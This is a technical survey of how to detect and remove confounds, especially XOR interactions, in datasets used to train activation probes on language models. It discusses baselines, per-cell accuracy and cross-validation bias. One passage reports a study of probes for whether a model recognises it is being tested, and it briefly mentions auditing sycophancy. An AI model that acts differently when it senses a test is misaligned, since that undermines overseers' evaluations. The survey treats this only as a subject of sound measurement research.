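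They tested how balancing affects each kind of feature on a task like the one in Doan and colleagues' study. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. When the groups differed only in whether the text ended in "!!", an irrelevant feature, accuracy was about the same on both. When the groups differed in how many words the two sentences shared, a necessary feature, models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones. The training data contained no low-overlap examples, so this is the same failure of coverage as training a truth probe only on affirmative statements.

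Erasing a necessary feature does not replace including both kinds of examples. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions in a model's representations that revealed word overlap, and accuracy on the hardest examples dropped sharply. Removing the directions for "!!" had little effect.

### How far to go

Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether a dataset can have no spurious correlations but still enough signal to learn from, and whether any balancing method could find one. They leave both questions open. They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable, because readers rely on default assumptions when context is missing, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. They make an exception for social biases, and they concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

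Their doubt is justified if the aim is to remove every correlation, since balancing on every combination of words leaves nothing to learn. But a probe builder usually wants only to balance on a short list of covariates, and full balance on that list leaves the label learnable as long as every cell can hold both labels. The argument about default assumptions is also weaker for probes, because a truth probe that relied on what usually goes together might accept that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, a mistake that Schwartz and Stanovsky note people often make.

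The difficulty is the covariates that aren't on the list. Marks saw no way to control for arbitrary Boolean combinations through data alone, while Shah expected most of them to be too weak to matter. But Marks thought dataset builders might be able to control for a feature such as "true according to Alice", which Shah noted would be useful for a model to track.

Marks's objection applies mainly to methods that control for combinations by listing them. True-false pairs control for every covariate the two statements share, recorded or not, but they don't help with covariates that never vary in the training data. For those, a builder must rely on Shah's expectation, which is reasonable for a speaker's name but fails for negation in early layers.

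### What to balance first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result that bears on the order in which to remove correlations. They study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Each input has *d* entries of +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two of them, and a third entry, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

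At first, the weights for both the shortcut and the XOR grow geometrically, but the shortcut's weights have a head start of a factor of about √*d*. Soon the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut. The examples where the shortcut works then have little error, so they contribute little to further updates, and learning of the XOR almost stops. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it doesn't. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the XOR without a shortcut.

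The near-total correlation is necessary for that final result but not for the shortcut's early lead. In simulations with 100 entries and a larger, constant λ, some neurons began to learn the XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

This supports balancing single covariates before combinations when the probe is a neural network and the label is a combination. For example, in a truth dataset with few negated statements, the truth of the underlying claim predicts the label almost every time. The parallel with the theorem is loose, since the theorem's shortcut is not one of the two entries that make up the XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar also note that discarding examples from the majority group raises λ, which should slow the learning of the shortcut.

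The proof is much less relevant to linear probes. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so if training runs to completion, the order in which the probe learns features doesn't affect the result. The theorem also treats the XOR as the target, whereas an interaction confound is an XOR that the probe should ignore. It doesn't show that such a confound is harmless once each covariate is balanced individually. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on an earlier proof that, when there is no shortcut, the same kind of network learns an XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than *d*. A neural-network probe trained on marginally balanced data could therefore learn the XOR of topic and polarity even if the language model has no direction for it.

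## Checking a dataset and a probe for leftover combinations

A dataset builder who balances only some combinations needs to know whether the others still predict the label. The quickest checks use only the dataset, so a researcher can run them before extracting any activations.

### Predicting the label from the covariates

A covariate-only classifier predicts the label from each statement's topic, polarity, length and other recorded properties, without using its activations. The researcher fits one version without interactions and one with them, then scores both on a test set with the same mix of statements as the training set. On the 70/30 dataset, a logistic regression with one weight for topic and one for polarity scores 50 per cent, and a version that can combine the two scores 70 per cent. The 20-point gap comes from the interaction confound. If the first version had also scored above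 chance, the dataset would lack marginal balance too.

Decision trees and boosted trees can find combinations that nobody listed. But a tree chooses one split at a time, and with exact marginal balance, a first split on topic or polarity alone does not improve the fit. Some boosting software then stops splitting and would score at chance even on the 100/0 dataset. A random training sample is rarely balanced exactly, so a first split usually gives a small improvement and the software continues. With few covariates, though, a logistic regression with one indicator per cell is safer.

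The test set must be large enough to show the gap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends planning audits as power calculations and gives a formula for the number of test examples. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of a miss, the formula gives about 6.2 / (3(*A* − ½)²), where *A* is the AUROC to detect. An auditor therefore needs 52 examples to detect an AUROC of 0.70, 206 for 0.60 and 824 for 0.55. The paper roughly doubles these numbers when the auditor pools scores across cross-validation folds.

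Sometimes the covariates alone predict the label nearly perfectly. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) tested a benchmark of dialogue excerpts labeled harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier that saw only construction details, such as the source dataset and the template family, reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946 (averaged over the three classes, with a maximum of 1). The paper therefore presents that benchmark as a test of the method, not as clinical validation, and adds a cleaner matched benchmark.

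A covariate can also predict the label in only one part of a dataset. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes for specious methodology and checked whether prompt length alone predicted the label. Length had an AUROC of 0.49 in one subject area, which is about chance, and 0.94 in another, because the templates there differed in length. The pooled AUROC of 0.81 does not show this interaction between length and subject, and a researcher who checked only the first area would have found no effect of length.

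The covariate-only check can't detect a confound in a property that nobody recorded. It also can't detect a covariate that never varies, such as polarity in an all-affirmative dataset.

### Predicting the label from the text

A classifier trained on the text can detect wording that the covariate list leaves out. Garg calls its score a floor, and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

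(probe − floor) / (1 − floor).

For truth datasets, Garg computes the floor without a language model, using counts of single words, adjacent word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on common ones. Garg fits a linear model, two kinds of boosted trees and a small neural network to these counts, picks the best on validation data, and scores it once on the test data.

On seven of the eleven truth datasets, the floor was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. It was 0.97 for "smaller than" statements and 0.99 for "larger than" statements, whose truth follows from the number words. Garg also trained floors on one kind of statement, tested them on another, and reported the results alongside Marks and Tegmark's published accuracies for LLaMA-2.

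| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities, negated cities | negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger than | smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording learned on one kind of statement does not help with the other, so the probes' success must come from the model. The first row's probes cover 94 per cent of the available distance, by the formula.

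The last two floors are below chance because the cues reverse. A large second number makes "*x* is larger than *y*" likely to be false and "*x* is smaller than *y*" likely to be true, so a classifier that learns the first rule gets every statement of the second kind wrong. The 13B probe may have scored 0.07 because it learned the same rule. But the model's truth axes for these two kinds of statement also point in opposite directions, which could also explain the score, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

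For the cities, the floor of 0.35 came from boosted trees that had memorised which city went with which country, and every pair reappears in the negated set with the opposite label. A linear model on the same counts scored 0.47. Garg notes that neither model was informative on the validation data, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary. The 70B probe scored a similar 0.37, more likely because truth probes invert on negations than because it memorised pairs.

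A high floor doesn't prove that a probe relies on wording. Garg's text classifiers identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, about as well as the published probes. The conversations came from models playing users with those attributes, so the text would reveal the attributes whether or not the probed model represents its user.

A low floor can also mislead, especially with interaction confounds. A linear classifier on word counts adds up one contribution per word, so it can't express the XOR of a topic word and "not". Suppose a layer has a direction for that XOR and none for truth. On the 70/30 dataset, the linear floor is 50 per cent and the probe scores 70 per cent, so under the formula the probe covers 40 per cent of the available distance, although all of that comes from the confound. Adding word pairs as features helps only when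 the two words are adjacent, as in "not terrible". Garg's trees and neural network can express an XOR, but they have to learn it from the training statements, while the language model may have already computed it.

Many studies use only linear text baselines. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits logistic regressions to words, word pairs and character sequences, and also tries text length alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier that includes question features and category indicators. These baselines control well for single cues, but neither multiplies one cue by another. Adding the covariates and their products to the text features fixes this. Garg's advice to report a series of increasingly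 rich floors is useful here because the rise from one floor to the next shows what the products add.

### Probing the embedding layer

The next check trains the same probe on the input embeddings, before the model has computed anything. Leung recommends it as a test of an experiment's validity that takes almost no extra work. It catches some cues that a word-count baseline misses. For example, Leung's sentiment probe scored perfectly on unseen words because similar adjectives have similar embeddings.

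A chance score at layer 0 rules out single-word cues but not combinations of them. An interaction confound would start at chance and become readable in later layers, as negated sentiment did, so its probe scores across layers would look the same as those of a property the model computes itself.

A layer-0 probe at the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark read the activation, scores at chance whatever confounds the dataset has, because the full stop has the same embedding in every statement. Averaging the embeddings over the whole statement, as Leung did, avoids this problem.

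To check whether a combination could harm the probe, the researcher can measure its direction at the layer the probe will use. The researcher first computes the mean activation of the true statements and of the false statements in each of the four cells, which gives eight means. With *y*, *a* and *b* coded as +1 or −1, multiplying each mean by its value of *ab* and averaging the results estimates **u**, the direction of the XOR. Multiplying by *y* instead estimates **v**, the direction of truth. Each group counts equally, so the 70/30 imbalance doesn't distort the estimates. In thousands of dimensions, noise makes both estimates too long. Estimating each vector twice, on separate halves of the data, and taking the dot product of the two estimates removes this bias from the squared length. Together with *m*, the two squared lengths give the XOR's effect on a difference-of-means score relative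 to that of truth.

### Accuracy in each cell

A probe's overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on one kind of example. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model is facing a test or an ordinary user. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and casual chat, so the label coincides with the format. Devbunova added casual prompts from a dialogue test and user messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the accuracy of probes on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

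| Prompts | Trained on the two usual groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User, casual format | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| User, benchmark format | 5.5% | 92.8% |

The usual probe is almost perfect on the two groups it learned from but averages 51 per cent over all four. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two usual groups, so length doesn't explain the failure. The second column is less conclusive than it looks because each source of prompts appears under only one label, so the improved probe could be recognising the sources. Testing it on new sources would settle this.

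Accuracy per cell isn't enough to reveal an XOR confound. In the earlier example with perpendicular unit vectors **v** and **u**, the difference-of-means probe trained on the 70/30 dataset was 80.7 per cent accurate in every cell of the jointly balanced test data, because the XOR helps one label exactly where it harms the other.

| Cell | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| geography, affirmative | 90.3% | 71.1% |
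| geography, negated | 71.1% | 90.3% |
| biology, affirmative | 71.1% | 90.3% |
| biology, negated | 90.3% | 71.1% |

The researcher should therefore report accuracy for each combination of cell and label, along with the worst of them.

These groups are often small, so their accuracy estimates are uncertain. At 80 per cent accuracy on 25 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 16 points either way. With 100 examples it extends about 8 points, and with 250 about 5.

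The lowest measured accuracy among many cells also tends to be below that cell's true accuracy. If a probe is 80 per cent accurate in every cell and the test set has 600 cells with 20 examples each, the chance that at least one cell scores 50 per cent or lower is about 79 per cent. The researcher can avoid this bias by finding the worst cell on half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

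Dividing data into cells also requires recorded covariates. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, point out that stratifying finds only confounders that someone already knows about. Their alternative for medical models compares predictions across groups of patients with deliberately different compositions. On data from 8,979 cancer patients, it detected, without using the cancer types, confounding by cancer type that AUROC had not revealed, and stratifying by type afterwards confirmed it. A probe builder could likewise change the mix of sources in the test data and see whether the scores drop.

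### Leaving a combination out of training

A stricter test is to leave one cell, such as negated statements about biology, out of the training data and score the probe on that cell. The training data still includes negated statements and statements about biology, but no negated statements about biology.

The dataset should be jointly balanced before a cell is held out. If negated biology is held out of the 70/30 dataset, half of the geography statements are true but only 30 per cent of the biology statements are, so topic becomes a confound by itself. A classifier that uses topic and polarity separately then scores 70 per cent on the three training cells and 30 per cent on the held-out cell. In a jointly balanced dataset, the remaining cells stay balanced, so a failure on the held-out cell comes instead from the XORs of truth with the covariates.

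Write **r**ₐ, **r**_b and **r**ₐb for the directions in which the activations vary with the XOR of truth and topic, of truth and polarity, and of all three. If the cells are equal in size and the directions are at right angles, training on the three cells gives a difference-of-means probe along

**v** + ⅓(**r**ₐ + **r**_b − **r**ₐb).

In the missing cell, topic and polarity are both −1, so truth enters the activation along **v** − **r**ₐ − **r**_b + **r**ₐb. The signal that remains is

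|**v**|² − ⅓(|**r**ₐ|² + |**r**_b|² + |**r**ₐb|²).

Leaving out every negated statement would subtract all of |**r**_b|² instead of a third of it. Leaving out one combination is therefore a weak test of any single covariate, and a researcher worried about polarity should leave out all the negated statements.

A probe can fail on a missing combination even if its training data were well designed. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, studies when a network that fits its training data is guaranteed to handle new combinations. In one example, the task is an XOR of three inputs, and training includes six of the eight combinations. The guarantee requires the network to follow the task's own steps, computing the XOR of the first two inputs and then combining the result with the third. That intermediate result must also take exactly two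 values, one for each outcome. A linear probe doesn't compute intermediate steps, so it relies on the language model having done so.

Training a second probe inside the missing cell helps locate the problem, as retrained probes did for negated statements. If the second probe also fails, more varied training data won't help at that layer. The researcher should choose the layer before looking at the missing cell. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this with nested cross-validation, which selects the layer using only the training folds.

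### Why random splits can push accuracy below chance

All of these checks depend on how the researcher splits the data into training and test sets, and a random split can undo exact balance. Suppose a dataset contains 100 statements and their 100 negations, and a random 80 per cent of the 200 go into training. The table shows the expected outcome for a classifier that ignores "not" and memorises whether each city-country pair went with "true" or "false".

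| Where the statement and its negation land | Pairs | Test statements | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| both in training | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| one in each | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| both in test | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| all pairs | 100 | 40 | 4 |

The classifier is right 10 per cent of the time. When only one member of a pair is in the training set, the held-out member has the opposite label, so what the classifier learned from the first leads it to mislabel the second. On the remaining eight statements, it does no better than chance.

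This is how a random split produced the scores below 50 per cent on Marks's shuffled model. Those probes' scores were less extreme than those of the classifier in the table because the probes couldn't memorise every pair.

The same problem arises in brain-imaging research. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with four runs, each containing condition A and condition B once. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second, whatever the condition, so the conditions have equal means. If a classifier trains on three runs and predicts the fourth, two of its three training runs have the opposite order to the test run, so its accuracy is 0 per cent.

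The bias is strongest when the test sets are small. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trained logistic regressions on random features and labels, holding out one example at a time. The average AUROC was 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5. Holding out a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, and the model's predictions shift towards that share. XOR labels can cause the same kind of failure. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a neural network scored above 90 per cent on unseen data with few cross-validation folds but well below 50 per cent with many.

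A dataset can therefore still be confounded when a covariate-only classifier scores below chance. The same bias can also cancel a real confound and leave the classifier at 50 per cent. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the main analysis, with the same splits, on the design variables alone. In their example, a *t*-test finds no difference in trial order between the conditions, but the cross-validated classifier scores 0 per cent on trial order, which reveals the problem.

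Splitting paired statements by base statement solves this problem by keeping each statement and its negation on the same side. The classifier in the table was then not trained on any test pair, and it scores 50 per cent on average. The split also balances individual words, because every training or test pair that mentions India contains one true statement and one false one. *CG-Probes* (2026) does something similar with patients' questions, pairing those on the same topic and assigning each cluster of topics to a single split.

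For data without natural pairs, Austin and colleagues propose keeping the label shares identical across folds or, when that isn't possible, removing a random training example with the opposite label for each test example. On their random data, both methods brought the average AUROC back to about 0.5. When checking for combinations, the researcher has to do this within each cell, because every cell can be slightly unbalanced even if the label shares are equal in the whole training set.
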